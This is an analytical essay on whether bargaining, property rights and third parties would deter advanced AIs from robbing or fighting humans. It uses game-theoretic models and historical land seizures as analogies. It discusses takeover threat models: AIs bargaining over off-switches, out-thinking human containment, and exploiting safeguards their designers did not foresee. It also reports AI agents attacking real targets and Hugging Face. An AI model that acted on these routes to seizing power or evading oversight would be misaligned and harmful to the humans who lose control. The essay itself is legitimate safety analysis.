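Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that agrees to keep an off-switch agrees to be weaker, and humans who let an AI improve itself agree to become the weaker side. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also gives them military strength. If each concession changes the balance only a little, the declining state accepts one demand after another and never fights. A mountain pass that changes the balance a great deal can cause war. In Powell's version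 of the model, a jump in the chance of winning has to be at least c / (1 − c) to make war certain, where c is the share of what the states are bargaining over that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the threshold is 0.25. An off-switch is like the mountain pass because it would change the balance a great deal. Access to one more company's servers or bank accounts would change it only a little, so humans might grant many such requests without reaching a point where resistance seemed worthwhile.

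Goldstein also expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war between them. AI abilities are hard to measure, test scores can't be converted into odds of winning, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Rapid change makes this worse because even an accurate estimate soon goes out of date. METR's difficulty with tasks above 16 hours is a small example.

He recommends better measurement and a cap on increases in AI capabilities. In the model above, a cap that only spreads the shift over more periods makes war less likely but leaves the final payment at 0.08. To protect the humans' share, the cap would have to keep p below 0.9.

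Humans may not behave like the single declining side in the model. The companies that build AI profit from its rise, while the losses would fall on everyone. Powell describes a similar problem within states, where the faction in power may choose war or peace according to what keeps it in office. Humans might therefore fail to act in time, even if acting together would have been in their interest. They might also fight one another, since a state that expects a rival to build superintelligence faces the same commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this creates a significant risk of an attack before anyone builds it.

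### Would AI arrive slowly enough?

Assadi wants AI to arrive gradually so that AIs have time to become part of the human system of property. When Filan described a future in which some AIs work with humans for a few decades before human labor becomes useless, Assadi agreed that this was what he had in mind. This picture depends heavily on his low estimate of the chance of a software intelligence explosion, 5 to 10 percent.

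He bases the estimate on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AIs do the research, better software means more research per day, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about 4.2 months and the one after that 3 months, and any number of doublings would fit within 21 months. In reality, some physical limit would stop the doublings. If r is 0.5 and the first doubling again takes six months, the second takes a year and the third takes two, so progress keeps slowing.

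The evidence about r is poor. Assadi thinks the best estimate comes from a chess program whose developers' work was recorded in detail, and that estimate is the lowest of those for software. Studies of crop yields usually find r below 1, while studies of computer chips have found values between 2.5 and 5. Assadi puts the chance that r has recently been above 1 in AI at about 50 percent. He then lowers that figure because past software progress happened while companies were also adding chips and data. In a software explosion, the number of chips would stay the same and the AIs would have to produce all their own data. He observes that AIs in a room could discover new facts about chess but not about geography. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but he chose the size of the reduction by judgment rather than deriving it from the model.

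Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how fast AI is taking over research work. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Also in September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", but Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who supplied the questions rejected the results in both case studies.

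The steady rise of Epoch's index is evidence that no explosion had begun by September. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because AIs had led much of the research at Anthropic for only a few months, and new methods take time to reach a released model. None of this shows that Assadi's figure is too low, but the rapid change at Anthropic is a reason to be less confident in it than he was in January.

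Power could also shift quickly without the kind of software explosion Assadi doubts. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware, and much of that pays for data centers. If chips and software improve together, AI could overtake humans within years.

Assadi's argument also depends on the law changing in time. AIs already work inside human companies, but the companies own them, and the AIs own nothing. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Gradual arrival on these terms gives only the companies a stake in property law. Assadi would not extend property rights to a model like Claude 4.5 Opus, only to later AIs with lasting goals. If legislators then took as long as Parliament did to reform married women's property law, the AIs might be the stronger side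 before they owned anything they could lose.

Fast progress could help his argument in another way. He imagines several classes of AI, of which the weakest are still useful but expect to become obsolete, so they would protect the property of humans who are already useless. Suppose that joining in a robbery of humans now would gain them 10 but lose them 30 when their own turn came. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, they would refuse only if they expected to be obsolete within about ten years. If progress were slower than that, the threat would be too distant to restrain them. Filan doubts that they would fear obsolescence at all, since it may be much easier to upgrade an AI than a human.

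### Thinking faster than the other side

A party that thinks faster can do more before the other side responds. Suppose the farmer needs k weeks to react after the restaurant owner stops paying. She makes 300 in each of those weeks instead of 100, and she does at least as well by staying honest when

δᵏ ≥ 2/3

If her δ is 0.95, she stays honest as long as he reacts within seven weeks but cheats if he needs eight, even if he is certain to find out. When AISI's agents attacked real targets, the institute contained them about an hour after discovering the attacks. An AI that worked a hundred times as fast as a person could do two and a half weeks of full-time human work in that hour.

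Automatic safeguards can make up for some of this. On May 6, 2010, trading programs helped push down the price of a major American stock-index future by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. The exchange's computers then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. No person could have decided to halt trading in time, but people had written the rule beforehand. Such a safeguard works only against dangers its designers foresaw, and a far more capable AI could look for one they had missed.

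Speed can also give an advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose striking first adds f to a side's chance of winning, and being struck first subtracts f. Powell shows that no division of the pie will keep both sides from attacking if 2f(1 − c) > c. With c at 0.2, this happens when f is above 0.125. Two evenly matched sides would reach that point if striking first gave each a 63 percent chance of winning. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot. Repeated dealings would not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that this alone explains many wars, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. But he thinks a large advantage to striking first leaves fewer settlements that both sides would accept and makes other disputes more dangerous.

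A slow party can still deter a fast one if its means of retaliation would survive the attack. Britain keeps a submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times, and the prime minister leaves its commander a letter to open if the government has been destroyed. The commander could wait days before acting on it. Humans facing a faster AI would need a way to hurt it that it couldn't find or disable. Protecting such a deterrent would be much harder against an opponent that is also better at searching and planning.

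Guarding against a fast opponent could also be expensive. Powell describes how such spending can cause war even without a shift in power. Suppose two sides together spend 25 percent of the resources they divide in each period on deterring each other, while a war would destroy 20 percent and make this spending unnecessary. Peace then leaves less to divide than war does, so at least one side would rather fight.

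Faster thinking has a less certain effect on patience. Thompson expects AI to be patient because it need not age, but an AI might discount the future by how much thinking it does rather than by calendar time. A person with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 is quite patient. An AI that discounted at the same rate per hour of thought, but thought a hundred times as fast, would have a yearly factor of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. It would take whatever it could get now, because next year's taxes would be worth almost nothing to it. An AI that wanted to have as many factories as possible in 2100 would have no such reason to hurry, however fast it thought.

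## Who else is watching or able to intervene

An AI that cared little about long-term consequences might still leave human property alone if a third party would punish it right away. A rival power may side with the weaker party. Traders and lenders may look at how a power treats others before deciding whether to deal with it. Some members of the stronger side may object to its actions, and a court may order it to pay compensation long afterward. Any of these can restrain a strong power, but they can also help it.

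### Rivals

For much of the eighteenth century, the Native nations around the Great Lakes could trade with both France and Britain, and each empire wanted them as allies against the other. After French Canada fell in 1760, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, saw less reason to please the nations and cut back the gifts of gunpowder and other goods they had come to expect. In 1763 several nations attacked British forts and captured eight. Britain later resumed the gifts.

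In *From Borderlands to Borders*, Adelman and Aron use "borderlands" to mean zones that rival empires contested. They argue that differences between frontiers came from these contests as well as from what the colonizers wanted. This qualifies Wolfe's distinction between colonizers who wanted labor and those who wanted land, because even colonizers who want people's land may treat them carefully if a rival would arm them.

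The War of 1812 ended this rivalry in the region. Many tribes fought on the British side, and their leaders hoped that a British presence or a separate territory would protect their land, as the American Battlefield Trust's *No Good Feelings* explains. In the Treaty of Ghent, signed in December 1814, the United States promised to restore everything the tribes had held in 1811. According to the National Park Service's *War's End*, the Americans ignored this promise and Britain had no interest in enforcing it.

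Tribes on the winning side did badly too. In August 1814 Andrew Jackson made the Creeks sign away more than 20 million acres, much of it belonging to Creeks who had fought beside him. American officials later argued that the promise at Ghent did not cover this land because the Creek war was already over. The National Park Service's *Re-drawing the Line* adds that once the British had gone, Americans saw little need for Native allies.

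Humans might be in a similar position among competing AIs. While two AIs were evenly matched, each might reward humans for help or offer them refuge from the other, as the rival does in Thompson's model. Those offers would probably end when one AI won or the two made peace. Humans would have little reason to trust an AI's promise to protect them from another AI unless it would lose something by breaking that promise.

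Rivals can also share the victim. In the 1770s, Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another, and none wanted another to take Poland alone, so they began dividing it among themselves. By 1795, after three partitions, Poland no longer existed as a state.

### Partners and dissenters

Philip II of Spain borrowed heavily from bankers in Genoa, who also moved money to his army in the Netherlands. When he stopped paying them in September 1575, they cut off the transfers, and hardly any other bankers would or could replace them. Philip's unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp in November 1576, and about a year later he reached a settlement with the Genoese. The economic historians Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth think he kept finding lenders partly because the bankers could stay united like this. The bankers provided a service he needed every month and could not take by force.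 They would have had much less influence if he had not needed their help for another ten years.

Dissenters on the stronger side delayed the sale of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation in what is now Oklahoma, but did not stop it. An 1867 treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any agreement to sell. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to divide part of the reservation into individual plots and sell the rest to the government for $2 million. The local Indian agent, a federal official who was also given land in the agreement, certified that there were 562 adult men, so 81 percent had apparently signed.

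The tribes soon complained that the interpreters had lied about the terms. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs forwarded a later protest with long comments about the alleged fraud and the missing signatures. In 1899 the Senate asked the Secretary of the Interior whether enough men had signed. He replied that an 1893 payment roll listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short. The Senate let the bill lapse. The next year the House attached the sale to a bill about a reservation in Idaho without changing the bill's title, and this version became law. The law no longer gave land to the agent and set aside 480,000 acres of shared pasture for the tribes, so the objections probably had some effect.

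### Courts that act later

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the sale. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to consider whether there had been fraud or too few signatures. The justices held that Congress could set aside a treaty with a tribe and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith. They said that anyone with a complaint should take it to Congress. They called the tribes wards of the nation and described the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property. The price was about 93 cents an acre, although the tribes claimed the interpreters had told them $2.50.

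By upholding the sale, the Court made it easier to take land from other tribes. The ruling set off a rush to divide reservations elsewhere, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025) reports that the Kiowas lost more than 90 percent of their land between 1887 and 1934. In 1955 a federal claims commission awarded the three tribes $2 million for land the government had taken illegally.

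The Lakotas, whom the courts call Sioux, eventually did better in court. In 1875 they refused to sell the Black Hills for less than $70 million, but the government offered $6 million. President Grant then secretly decided that the army should stop keeping miners out. The next year Congress refused to pay for more food for the Lakotas unless they gave up the hills, and in 1877 it took the hills.

The Lakotas could not sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They filed a claim in 1923 and lost in 1942. They tried again before the new claims commission and lost in 1954, but won there in 1974. A higher court then ruled that the 1942 decision blocked the main part of their claim, and Congress let them start over in 1978. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million for the land's value in 1877, plus interest. The Court held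 that judges had to examine the historical record instead of presuming that Congress had acted in good faith.

The lower court had set the interest at 5 percent a year, which brought the total to about $105 million (U.S. Court of Claims, *Sioux Nation of Indians*, 1979). A former trustee of the fund explained in PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* that the Lakotas refused the money because they want the land, much of which the federal government still owns. They had still not accepted it in April 2025 (Nauman, *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale*, 2025). The fund's value was not public, but people guessed it had passed $1 billion.

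A payment this late could hardly have deterred anyone in 1877. Suppose Congress had known for certain that it would owe $105 million in 1980, and had used a yearly discount factor of 0.95. Compounded over 103 years, that factor falls to about 0.005, so the future payment would have counted for only about $0.5 million, compared with the land's value of $17.1 million. The interest was simple, so it did not itself earn interest. If it had compounded, the debt would have grown to about $2.6 billion and would have counted for about $13 million in 1877. An agreement with AI could therefore make late redress a stronger deterrent by adding compound interest.

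Someone would still have to make the AI pay any compensation a court awarded. The Lakotas got their hearing because Congress allowed it, and they received a monetary award because the government accepted its own courts' judgment. Judges with no power over a far more capable AI could help humans only if that AI, or other AIs, obeyed them voluntarily.

### The fear of being next

Assadi's case for AI property rights relies mainly on how future partners would react. He asks why the other 49 states don't take everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They have enough votes to amend the Constitution and remove all of Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next. People would then work and invest less, so the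 thieves would have less to buy.

However, as Filan pointed out in the podcast, Alaskans are in much the same position as other Americans. If humans no longer did any useful work, an AI that did might not see itself in their place. Assadi therefore relies on the weaker types of AI, which still work alongside the strong ones but expect to become obsolete. Like the humans, they would then own property but do no useful work. A rule that lets the strong rob such owners would be bad for these AIs, as it would for anyone else who expects to stop working.

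This fear protects humans only if the weak AIs can act on it. Assadi thinks they might strike or demand higher wages, and the strong ones could then lose more than they gained from the robbery. Filan imagined that strong AIs doing 60 percent of the work might also kill the weaker ones doing the other 40 percent and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weak AIs could wreck their computers first, since computers are easier to ruin than land. Small models might also remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so the strong AIs would have to build more of them. Filan expected owners to guard valuable computers better, and Assadi agreed that nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

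The argument also assumes that AIs keep becoming obsolete. Filan suggested that progress might stop when designers had found the best possible use of every atom. Assadi answered that the most useful kind of worker could still change with fashion. He recalled a craze for rubber wristbands from his boyhood, and the AIs best at making those might not be the best at making whatever came next. Changing fashion seems a weak basis for the fear, because if the AIs could be adapted to each new fashion, they would have little reason to see themselves as future victims.

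Filan also worried that the first AI to rob humans would make the others less reluctant to do the same. If each AI independently has a 0.5 percent chance of starting to rob humans, a hundred AIs have a 39 percent chance of producing at least one robber, and five hundred have a 92 percent chance. Adding AIs therefore adds possible robbers as well as possible guardians. Assadi thinks the other AIs might police a robber to protect the system, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land.

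### Hens and treaty bots

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would draw the lesson Assadi expects. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. Two AIs could likewise agree on what belongs to each of them without agreeing that anything belongs to humans, so each could rob humans and still be a reliable partner to the other.

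The comparison leaves out that hens never owned the eggs under the farmer's law. Humans would start out as owners under the same law as the AIs, which is why Assadi wants AIs to join that system early. But Lone Wolf's people also held their land under a federal treaty, and the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of that land by treating them as wards whose property Congress could manage. AIs could similarly declare humans incompetent and call the seizure of their property guardianship, perhaps without having to abolish property law or admit to breaking it.

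Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may have better ways to decide whom to trust. One AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it is planning a theft. If that proved hard, AIs could redesign themselves so that others could read their intentions. Two AIs could also merge, or jointly build a new AI to represent the interests of both. Humans could not take part because they would be unable to check such designs.

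Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans do, but not perfectly. He argues that the neural networks behind today's AIs are opaque even to the AIs themselves, so an AI can't prove what it will do just by showing its code. He thinks the most interesting proposal is a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. But during construction, one party could hide a flaw that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find.

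If treaty bots have this weakness, weak AIs, much like humans, could not verify the strong ones' promises and would have to judge them by how they had treated others. This supports Assadi's argument, but the strongest AIs could still cooperate among themselves, and they may not need the rest. AIs can also act together without reading each other's minds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used a message board.

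### How much alarm is enough

A simple condition shows what the two sides disagree about. It is only an illustration and does not come from any of these authors. Suppose an AI gains G at once by robbing humans. With probability q, others read the robbery as a threat to themselves and trade less with the robber, which costs it L in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, the robbery does not pay if

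q × L × δ / (1 − δ) > G

If G is 10, L is 1 and δ is 0.95, then δ / (1 − δ) is 19, and the AI would hold back only if q were greater than 10 / 19, or about 0.53. With a δ of 0.99, it would hold back if q were above about 0.10. With a δ of 0.9, it would not hold back even if alarm were certain. In these terms, Assadi thinks q is high, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to zero.

The condition assumes that the others never forget. If their distrust instead fades by a fifth each period, the losses become L, 0.8L, 0.64L and so on, and the robber loses at most

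L × δ / (1 − 0.8δ)

With a δ of 0.95, this comes to just under 4, less than the gain of 10. It would stay below 5 however patient the robber was. An AI could therefore profit from robbing humans even if every other AI was alarmed at first, as long as they gradually came back to trade.

### Seizures confined to one group

The best historical tests of q are cases where a government robbed one group while property law kept working for most other people. About half a million Jews in Germany lived under such a government from 1933. The Nazis pressed them to sell their businesses cheaply. After the pogrom of November 1938, they fined them a billion Reichsmarks and barred them from most trade. From November 1941 the state automatically took the property of the Jews it deported, and it then murdered most of them. Officials did much of this through decrees, tax forms and public auctions.

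Most other owners did not act as though they would be next. The historian Frank Bajohr estimated that at least 100,000 people in and around Hamburg bought goods at auctions of Jewish property. The economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner argued in 2006 that industrial companies still made their own investment decisions and planned for long-term profits. The historian Peter Hayes replied that owners had less freedom than this suggests, because they knew what the state could do to them. It had forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers to give up his company in 1933, and it took Fritz Thyssen's steel fortune after he fled in 1939. So some owners probably felt threatened, but they had more reason to fear disobeying the regime than being treated like Jews, and they obeyed the government and kept trading with it.

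Assadi supports his argument with the pastor Martin Niemöller's confession that he did not speak out when the Nazis came for other groups. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime when it targeted Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that people protect themselves by not violating the rights of others. But Niemöller was confessing that he had failed to see this in time. His story suggests that the danger can be real while q stays low.

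The United States provides a second test. In 1942 the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast. Many had only days to sell or store what they owned. A federal commission estimated in 1983 that their uncompensated property losses were between $41 million and $206 million, in 1945 dollars. Some white farmers' groups had lobbied for the removal, and one of their spokesmen openly admitted to selfish motives. During the war more than 80 million Americans bought war bonds, many of which reached their full value only after ten years. Patriotism explains much of that, but there is little sign that the removal made other Americans trust the government less with their own property.

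In a similar case in Alaska itself, the federal government sold timber in 1951 from land that the Tee-Hit-Ton, a Tlingit clan, had long occupied. In 1955 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the clan nothing because Congress had never formally recognized its ownership. Other Alaskans did not conclude that the government could take their houses, since they had deeds. But if the other 49 states robbed everyone in Alaska, owners elsewhere would be alarmed because they hold the same kind of title. AIs might think that humans hold a different kind of title from their own.

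Assadi's own proposal depends partly on this ability to treat one kind of property separately. Companies would no longer own their AIs, but humans would keep their land, shares and other businesses. He compares this to the abolition of slavery. In 1865 American slaveholders lost their legal claim to about four million people, nearly always without compensation, and investors kept financing railroads. Abolition ended a grave wrong, and it also showed that a government can cancel one kind of ownership without frightening people who own other things.

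When one group is robbed, other owners are sometimes right to worry that they will be next. Philip IV of France expelled the Jews in 1306 and took their property. The next year he arrested the Templars, a military order that also served as bankers, and in 1311 he turned on Italian moneylenders. He was short of money, and robbing one rich group did not solve that problem for long. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology, which he does not expect of most AIs. An AI that robbed humans for gain would be more like Philip, and others might fear it more because it would have a motive to rob any group with property worth taking.

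We can't estimate q from these cases, but the German and American ones make 0.53 look high for a seizure with a clear boundary. Much would depend on how the AIs interpreted the seizure. If they saw it as AIs robbing humans, they would all be safely on the other side of the boundary from the victims. But the weaker AIs would have reason to resist if they saw it as the strong robbing owners who were no longer useful.

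### Many AIs or one

This matters only if there is more than one AI. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts any amount of powerful machinery as a single AI if it does not seriously compete with itself. By this definition, a million copies with the same goal are one AI, and so are two former rivals that have built a joint successor. Counting companies or models could therefore badly overstate the number of independent watchers.

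| Third party | Many AIs with different aims | A single dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | May shelter humans or divide their property | None |
| Future partners | May refuse to trade with a thief if they feel threatened | None that it needs |
| Dissenters | Some AIs may object and have the power to interfere | Only if its copies can disagree |
| Courts | Can enforce a ruling if enough AIs support them | Can order only what the AI accepts |

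Copies of an AI can dissent, but this is unreliable. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part, and the attack continued without it. A designer could try to make some copies more cautious than others, but a single AI trying to act as a unit would have good reason to remove that difference.

Assadi agrees that property rights would not protect humans from a single dominant AI. If it could meet all its own needs, losing the trust of trading partners could not hurt it. He told Filan that a 5 to 10 percent risk would remain under his proposal, and this possibility accounts for much of it. He thinks other measures would have to address it, such as law professor Gabriel Weil's idea of making companies pay punitive damages if they come close to causing an intelligence explosion. Courts would impose these damages while humans could still enforce their rulings.

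Assadi and Filan also discussed whether parties that can never meet might cooperate by predicting each other's choices, which writers on AI call acausal coordination. If so, even a single AI might care about civilizations in other galaxies. Assadi thinks this could work between parties that know enough to simulate each other, but not between parties that know nothing about each other, because one can imagine a civilization that wants anything, including one that would punish the AI for being kind. Filan thinks an AI could reason about civilizations that evolved somewhat as ours did. For this to protect human property, the AI would also have to believe that those civilizations cared whether it robbed humans.
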